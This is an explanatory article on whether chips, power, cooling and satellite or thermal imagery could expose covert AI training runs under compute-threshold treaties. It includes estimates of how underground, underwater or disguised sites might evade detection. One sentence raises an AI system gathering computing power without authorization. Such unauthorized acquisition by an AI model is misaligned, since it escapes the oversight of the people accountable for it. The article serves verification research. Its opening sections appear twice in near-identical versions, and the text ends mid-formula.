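# Can physical supply chains reveal covert AI training or resource acquisition?

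## What does a hidden training run need, and what traces does it leave?

Training a large AI model takes specialized chips, a building to hold them, a lot of electricity, cooling equipment and people. Each of these leaves records or visible traces. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have therefore asked whether these traces could expose a secret training run, or someone gathering computing power without permission. That depends heavily on how big the secret effort has to be.

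To train a model, a program processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot, is called inference. Training takes a vast amount of ordinary arithmetic. One operation, such as a multiplication, is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training runs of recent leading language models at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, a run of that size would take about 400 million years.

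AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of about 500 large systems, identifies AI chips by the low-precision number formats that training uses, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and very fast memory. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that became widespread in 2023.

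The chips sit in data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that catalogs the largest ones, counts neighboring buildings (roughly, less than 10 km apart) as a single AI data center if they run AI hardware under one owner or operator. AI data centers use much more power in a given space than older data centers do. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center without AI. All of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of the heat has to stand outdoors.

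### A site, its use and its authorization

People often confuse three questions. The first is whether a large computing site exists, which concerns buildings and hardware. The second is who uses the site and for what, which mostly concerns contracts and software. The third is whether a company, a government agency or an AI system acting on its own could be gathering computing power without authorization.

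A data center's user can change without any change to its roof or power line. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, trained its Grok 4 model at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, but in June 2026 Epoch AI listed the site's user as Anthropic, a competitor. The same table listed no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, now the fifth-largest known site in the world by power. Epoch AI has since started a separate database of who uses AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it as three separate things to estimate.

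Authorization is even harder to judge from the outside. Many large systems rent out capacity over the internet, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a project can get thousands of chips without building a data center. A site can also be missing from every public list for ordinary commercial reasons. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. Almost all of the rest was presumably ordinary business.

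Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, separate two tasks, locating the chips and then verifying that the chips at known locations are not being used for a forbidden training run. Locating the chips comes first because nobody can inspect the workload of a site they do not know about.

### How many chips, how much power

Two formulas give the size of the thing to hide:

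chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

power = chips × watts per chip, including overhead

Chips run at only a share of their peak speed during training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a run gets 40% of the advertised speed and lasts 100 days, and both are reasonable defaults.

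A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be about twice the size of the largest for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2026 (Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26). An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 290,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would draw about 380 megawatts (MW). Pilz and colleagues equate 300 MW with the electricity consumption of 250,000 households.

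The figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip is uncertain. The chip itself uses about 0.7, and the rest goes to the server around it, networking and cooling. Berg and Ho start from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and add a tenth for overhead, which comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kilowatt. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 to get peak demand for the whole site, based on the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, and that ratio would put an H100 at 1.7. The 380 MW estimate could therefore be anywhere from 290 to 490 MW, though the difference hardly matters to somebody searching a country for a hidden site.

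Other assumptions move the result more:

- **Number format.** The 10^15 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic the H100 is about twice as fast, and a run that could use it throughout would need about 146,000 chips and 190 MW.
- **Patience.** Over 300 days instead of 100, the same run needs about 96,000 chips and 125 MW. Developers have made use of this already. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training size since 2018, by Epoch AI's reckoning.
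- **Research.** The formula covers only the final run. Ostrovsky reports that for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training came to less than a quarter of the computing they spent on research and development. A secret project that had to do its own experiments would need several times as much chip time, though it could spread the work out or borrow from published research.

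By the same calculation, a 10^24 FLOP run needs a thousandth of those resources, or about 290 chips and 0.4 MW. Four of the Nvidia racks described above can hold about that many chips, so the hardware would fit in a room, whereas the larger run would be a national-scale construction project. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 per H100, the chips would cost about $9 million for the smaller run and about $9 billion for the larger one.

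### What the rules forbid

Whether a searcher is looking for the construction project or the room depends on the rule's compute threshold. Existing laws set fairly high thresholds, and crossing them triggers paperwork rather than a ban. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers of such models with revenues above $500 million must publish a safety and security framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Someone who hid a run from either law would be evading a disclosure duty.

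Proposed treaties go further. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. Some existing models exceed it. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a ceiling on total FLOP: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

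The table applies the two formulas to each line, with the same 100 days, 40% and 1.3 kilowatts.

| Total FLOP | Rule | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins (MIRI proposal) | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^24 | Ban (MIRI proposal) | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk (EU); ban in one proposal | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | Frontier model (California) | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^27 | Ban in two proposals | 290,000 | 380 MW |

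Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect an undisguised data center of 10 MW or more, but may miss smaller ones. This figure comes from a single open analysis, so it is rough. On the assumptions above, a 10 MW site could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need a much larger site to finish in the same time, so physical evidence would strongly support enforcement of a ban at that level. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would also have to cover sites about 25 times too small to detect reliably this way.

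Scher and colleagues plan to enforce their ceiling by tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. They would locate the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The limit makes sense because, by the formula, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 in under three weeks, so someone could cross the lower threshold outside a monitored facility without breaking the chip limit.

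### A fixed run gets smaller every year

The H100 is no longer a new chip, and each new generation needs less power and fewer chips for a run of a given size. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Pilz and colleagues, who measured whole systems, found 34%. At 40%, the power needed for the 380 MW run falls to about 270 MW after one year, 140 MW after three and 70 MW after five. Epoch AI also finds that 16-bit performance per chip rises 36% a year, which over five years would reduce the number of chips needed from 290,000 to about 62,000.

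The power needed for a given amount of computing has already fallen. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 data, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas has 824 MW of power for its computing equipment and a capacity of about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip in a server full of actual H100s.

Better training methods also shrink the facility a hidden run needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that and the hardware trend both continue, matching what a 10^27 FLOP run can produce today would take only about 5 MW in three years. A treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to lower its ceiling every year, and the ceiling would eventually fall below the size of run that anyone can detect from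 outside. This seems to me the most serious difficulty in the subject, and better cameras would not solve it.

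## What does a hidden training run need, and what traces does it leave?

Training a large AI model takes specialized chips, a building to hold them, a lot of electricity, cooling equipment and people. Each leaves records or visible signs. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have therefore asked whether these traces could expose secret training or an unauthorized buildup of computing power. The answer depends heavily on how large the secret effort has to be.

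To train a model, a program processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. (Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot, is called inference.) Training takes a vast amount of ordinary arithmetic. One operation, such as a multiplication, is called a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent leading language models at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that many would take about 400 million years.

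AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend, are processors built for this arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified them by features such as support for the low-precision number formats used in training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and very fast memory when compiling its dataset of about 500 large systems. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that became widespread in 2023.

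The chips sit in data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that catalogs the largest ones, counts neighboring buildings (roughly, less than 10 km apart) as a single AI data center if they run AI hardware under one owner or operator. These data centers use much more power in a given space than older ones do. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center without AI. All of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of it has to stand outdoors.

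### A site, its use and its authorization

People often confuse three questions. The first is whether a large computing site exists, which is about buildings and hardware. The second is who uses the site and for what, which is mostly about contracts and software. The third is whether a company, a government agency or an AI system acting on its own is gathering computing power without permission.

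An observer can know that a data center exists without knowing who uses it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, trained its Grok 4 model at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. In June 2026, Epoch AI's table of data centers listed Anthropic, a competitor, as the user of Colossus 1. The change of user need not have altered the building's roof or power line. The same table listed no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, now the fifth-largest known site in the world by power. Epoch AI has since started a separate database of chip users, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate things to estimate.

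It is even harder to tell from the outside whether a training run is authorized. Pilz and colleagues point out that many large systems rent out capacity over the internet, so a project can get thousands of chips without building a data center. A site can also be missing from every public list for ordinary commercial reasons. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. Presumably almost all of the remaining 56% was ordinary business.

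*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into two tasks, first locating the chips and then checking that the chips at known locations are not being used for a forbidden training run. Locating them has to come first because nobody can inspect the workload of a site they do not know about.

### How many chips, how much power

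Two formulas give the size of the thing to hide:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

power = chips × watts per chip, including overhead

Chips reach only a share of their advertised peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume that a training run achieves 40% of that peak and lasts 100 days, which are both reasonable defaults.

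A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be about twice as large as the largest for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2026 (Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26). An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Finishing the run in that time therefore takes about 290,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they draw about 380 megawatts (MW). Pilz and colleagues equate 300 MW with the consumption of 250,000 households.

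The figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip is uncertain. The chip uses about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the server around it, networking and cooling. Berg and Ho start from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and add a tenth for overhead, which comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kilowatt. Epoch AI, working from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, multiplies chip power by 2.44 to get peak demand for the whole site, which would put an H100 at 1.7 kilowatts. The 380 MW estimate could therefore be as low as 290 MW or as high as 490 MW, but the difference hardly matters to somebody searching a country for a hidden site.

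Other assumptions change the result more. The 10^15 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and a run that could use it throughout would need about 146,000 chips and 190 MW. The original 16-bit run would need about 96,000 chips and 125 MW if it lasted 300 days instead of 100. Developers already train for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training size since 2018.

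However, the formula covers only the final run. Ostrovsky reports that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used less than a quarter of their research and development computing for final training. A secret project that had to do its own experiments would need several times more chip time than the final run alone, though it could spread the work out or use published research.

A 10^24 FLOP training run needs a thousandth as many chips and a thousandth as much power, or about 290 chips and 0.4 MW. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold about that many chips and fit in a room, whereas the larger run needs an industrial site that uses as much power as a city. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 per H100, the chips cost about $9 million for the smaller run and about $9 billion for the larger one.

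### What the rules forbid

Whether a searcher is looking for an industrial site or a room depends on the rule's compute threshold. The laws now in force set fairly high thresholds, and exceeding one brings duties rather than a ban. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers of such models must publish a safety and security framework if their revenues exceed $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Someone who hid a run from the Californian authorities would be evading a disclosure duty.

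Proposed treaties go further. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. The ban's threshold is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. It would rule out new training runs as large as some already completed, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's figures. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four cap total FLOP, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

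With the same 100 days, 40% and 1.3 kilowatts, the lines work out like this:

| Total FLOP | Rule | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins (MIRI proposal) | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^24 | Ban (MIRI proposal) | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk (EU); ban in one proposal | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | Frontier model (California) | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^27 | Ban in two proposals | 290,000 | 380 MW |

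Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably identify an undisguised data center of 10 MW or more, but may miss smaller ones. This figure is rough because it comes from a single open analysis. On the assumptions above, a 10 MW data center could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. A run that broke a ban at 10^27 FLOP would need far more than 10 MW to finish in that time. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to cover data centers as small as about 0.4 MW, which satellites may miss.

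To enforce their ceiling, Scher and colleagues would look for buildings, but they would also locate existing chips by every available means, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The limit of 16 makes sense because, by the formula, that many H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would pass 10^22 in under three weeks, however, so an unmonitored run could cross the lower threshold even if everybody respects the limit on chips.

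### A fixed run gets smaller every year

The H100 is no longer a new chip, and with each generation a run of a given size needs less power and fewer chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Pilz and colleagues, who measured whole systems, found 34%. At 40%, the 380 MW run would need about 270 MW after one year, 140 MW after three and 70 MW after five. Epoch AI also finds that 16-bit performance per chip rises 36% a year. At that rate, the run would need about 62,000 chips after five years instead of 290,000.

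The power needed for a given amount of computing capacity has already fallen somewhat. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 data, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas has 824 MW of power for computing equipment and a capacity of about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip in a server of actual H100s.

Better training methods also reduce the size of the run that inspectors must detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continues along with the hardware trend, matching what a 10^27 FLOP run can produce today would need only about 5 MW in three years. Lawmakers have partly anticipated this: the European Commission must amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But a treaty meant to keep a particular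 ability out of reach would have to keep lowering its ceiling, eventually to a level where runs are not visible from outside. Better cameras would not solve this problem, which is why MIRI's proposal also restricts research into training methods.

A rule aimed only at the largest runs of the day would not have this problem. Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is faster than efficiency improves, and Ostrovsky finds that the power needed to train such a model has roughly doubled each year.

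The largest known sites are growing to match, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late November 2026, the largest site by power was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power, to which cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50%. The largest by computing capacity was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's list of data centers puts Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, while its trends page has 1.5 million for the same month, so these estimates are loose even when nobody is hiding anything. On the lower figure, Colossus 2 could finish the 10^27 run in about 26 days. Such a run might therefore be easy to hide inside a well-known site, even if it would be very hard to hide at a new site in an empty field.

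### The traces, and who can see them

| Input | Trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and shipping records | Manufacturers, customs and export officials, inspectors |
| Building | Construction work, permits | Satellites, local officials, neighbors |
| Electricity | Requests to connect to the grid; a heavy load that barely varies between day and night | Utilities, regulators |
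| Cooling | Chillers and cooling towers outdoors | Satellites, aircraft |
| Staff | Builders, engineers and researchers who know about the project | Journalists, intelligence services, whistleblower programs |

A run of 10^27 FLOP at a new site leaves traces in every row of the table. Stargate Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, from several organizations, and vetting that many people is hard. At 10^24 FLOP, the chips and the people still leave traces, but building and cooling leave almost none. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container, with cooling units like those on ordinary commercial buildings, and that a 100-kilowatt load blends in with those of millions of mid-size business customers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centers, partly because small sites are so hard to spot and partly because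 developers may learn to split one training run across many sites.

The people who might look for a hidden training run have very different access to evidence, and independent researchers have the least. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using news reports, commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures, all of which, except the images, depend on someone having recorded something. A regulator can order companies and utilities on its own territory to hand over records, but has little power abroad. Treaty inspectors can count chips and install cameras, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that they could also check data centers for hidden rooms. They can go only where the treaty lets them, so several proposals include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites the inspected country has not declared.

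A rival state may have no legal access, but it has spies, intercepted communications and its own satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the physical methods by the help each one needs. Aircraft need permission to enter the airspace, or have to enter covertly. Monitoring power consumption requires a utility's cooperation. Satellites need neither permission nor cooperation, so a government can immediately start using them to monitor a state it distrusts.

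## What can satellite images show about a data center?

A satellite image shows only the outside of a building, so analysts have to infer how many AI chips are inside. The best clue is the outdoor cooling equipment, because its size indicates how much electricity the chips can use. Epoch AI has used this method on dozens of sites and publishes its formulas and known errors.

### From a picture to a number of chips

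A search for a data center usually starts with a written source, such as a news report, rather than a satellite image. If the source names only a town or county, Epoch AI's analysts look through images of the whole area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings on it to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

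Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are recognizable if each pixel covers 50 cm or less, but counting fans requires about 30 cm per pixel.

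Images taken over months or years show when a data center was built. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters per pixel, which is too coarse to show fans but detailed enough to show when workers clear the land and put up the buildings. It is harder to tell when a building starts running, because servers can go in after the outside looks finished. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, about a site in Nebraska, puts the start of one building in November 2024, eight months after its roof was complete, but Epoch AI was not confident that it was running until April 2025.

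Next, the analysts identify the cooling equipment. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers, which evaporate water, have fewer and much larger ones. Misidentifying the equipment can make the whole estimate wrong. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

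The analysts then count the units and fans and measure the fans' diameter. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat such equipment can remove. Two formulas convert the heat to power:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. By default, Epoch AI sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for everyone else.

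According to product specifications, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model estimates, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors so far. Where it had another way to estimate a site's power, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, so these checks are weaker evidence of accuracy than independent tests would be.

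A permit provided another check on the model. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in the permit implies about 212 MW. However, Epoch AI's page for the site gives each building only 79 MW of IT power, and ordinary overhead cannot explain so large a gap. The permit therefore supports using fans to estimate heat, but provides little evidence about using heat to estimate IT power.

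Combining several kinds of evidence is safer. For OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Finally, the analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. This depends on the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. If the owner has not disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This guess can greatly change the estimate of computing capacity. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that a building that opened in April 2024 has 40,000 H100-equivalents and one that opened in mid-2026 has 111,000, although both have 79 MW of IT power. Satellite images would not show whether Google had filled the newer building with older chips.

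### What the database covers

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. By then, Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site by power, with 1,246 MW of IT power. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed it at 946 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The interval is wide at least partly because the world's total number of AI chips is also an estimate.

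Most of the sites are in the United States, and most opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI says it misses sites too obscure for anyone to have reported, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Even one site just below 100 MW could perform more than twice as many FLOP in 100 days as California's threshold for a frontier model.

The cooling method also fails for some large buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get packed more densely, but someone trying to hide a site might accept a lower density.

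### Announcements compared with images

Satellite images can reveal when a company exaggerates its construction progress. In October 2024, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before is consistent with this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows bare earth in the eastern part of the site, where workers had not finished the foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, but its schedule also slipped, from a working data center by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an initial phase in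 December 2026.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but photographs taken from a hired airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. Turbines can also be counted in satellite images. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that the authorities had approved by then.

The power estimate for Colossus 1 was much rougher. Its cooling equipment suggested 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The substations gave a closer answer. The study's author inferred that a new one would deliver about 150 MW because it was about as big as a neighbor with a published capacity of 150, and the local utility did announce a further 150 MW. (The author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of the cooling method.)

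Even a rough estimate from satellite images can refute a large claim about a data center's capacity. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but an image published by Epoch AI researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Satellites can also detect exhaust from on-site power plants. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument, which measures air pollution every hour over the contiguous United States. They averaged two weeks of measurements at a time and found a plume from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, starting in December 2025. After February 2026, the plant emitted about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, 19 times the level expected from its permit. At the expected level, the method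 would not have detected the plant. Exhaust can therefore reveal a plant with poor pollution controls, but an operator can avoid being detected this way by installing better ones.

### Horinger

All of these companies publicize their data centers to some extent, and American permits are often online. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because much less is public. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

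Cottier and Bye checked whether the buildings were running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored "ghosts" on the fans. The ghosts appear when a fan is moving because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates that 170 MW of IT power is now in use and expects 216 MW when the last of the four opens, around the end of December 2026. That total is below 286 MW because Epoch AI scales its estimates down to match the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

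Cottier and Bye infer that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, based on Huawei's estimated chip sales and a four-month delay before installation. Together these chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is so wide that a government relying on this estimate could not tell whether the site exceeded a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

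Epoch AI considers the estimate plausible partly because it would account for about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026. That shows the estimate is not absurdly large, but the sales figures are also Epoch AI's own estimates, and nobody outside Huawei has checked the real number. Horinger was also not hidden, since construction began after an official ceremony and a local government announcement helped to date the fourth building. The case shows that outsiders can roughly measure a known Chinese site, which is easier than finding one that nobody has mentioned.

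### What heat can show

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and rarely show whether a finished building is in use. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, and they also work at night. The Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of only 100 meters, so a large data hall fills a few pixels. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters. That should be enough to distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises such images to investors as a way to see when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement. SatVu, which sells the images, presents no test of how often this works.

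Thermal satellite images may not reveal a data center, because its waste heat does not necessarily warm the roof. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports on 13 years of such images of 12 data centers near Tokyo. At night, when waste heat should stand out most, the temperature directly above them hardly changed after they opened. By day, the ground was about 2 °C cooler than before, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. These results weaken the case for infrared imaging in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which called it particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because their heat is hard to mask.

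In drier climates the researchers found warming at night, but it appeared during construction, before the servers were running, and ordinary warehouses have the same effect. A warm roof alone is therefore weak evidence of an operating data center. Warm chillers and an active substation are better evidence, but detecting them requires the finer resolution. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for a temperature that stays within a narrow range all day, since the chips run constantly.

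Bitcoin mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and some factories also run around the clock. SatVu's example of a data center it can inspect from orbit is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which is full of computers but not AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten quote official figures of 137 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. Rows of backup generators would suggest a data center rather than a mine, since a mine doesn't need to keep running during a power cut. However, Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup power for only part of their load.

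### Underground, underwater and in disguise

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Putting it underground would hide the roof, walls and construction site, but the excavated rock would still have to be moved elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 2,000 square meters of floor space. At that density, the 290,000 chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 58,000 square meters. With a 5-meter ceiling, that means removing 290,000 cubic meters of rock, or 29,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each, not counting access tunnels. A run of 10^25 FLOP would require only 290 truckloads, which few people would notice.

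Building in an existing mine would avoid most of the digging and help explain the truck traffic, but the electricity and heat would be harder to explain. A site with 290,000 H100s would have to remove about 380 MW of heat, through cooling towers or ventilation shafts much larger than most mines need. It would also need a power line or its own power plant. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to large industrial plants, and they think buried lines are unlikely to supply any large data center today. Scher and Thiergart add that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction.

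Pumping the heat into water would hide it better. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, about 35 meters down. It would release 150 to 200 MW. Whether a satellite could notice the warmer water depends on how much water carries the heat away:

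temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

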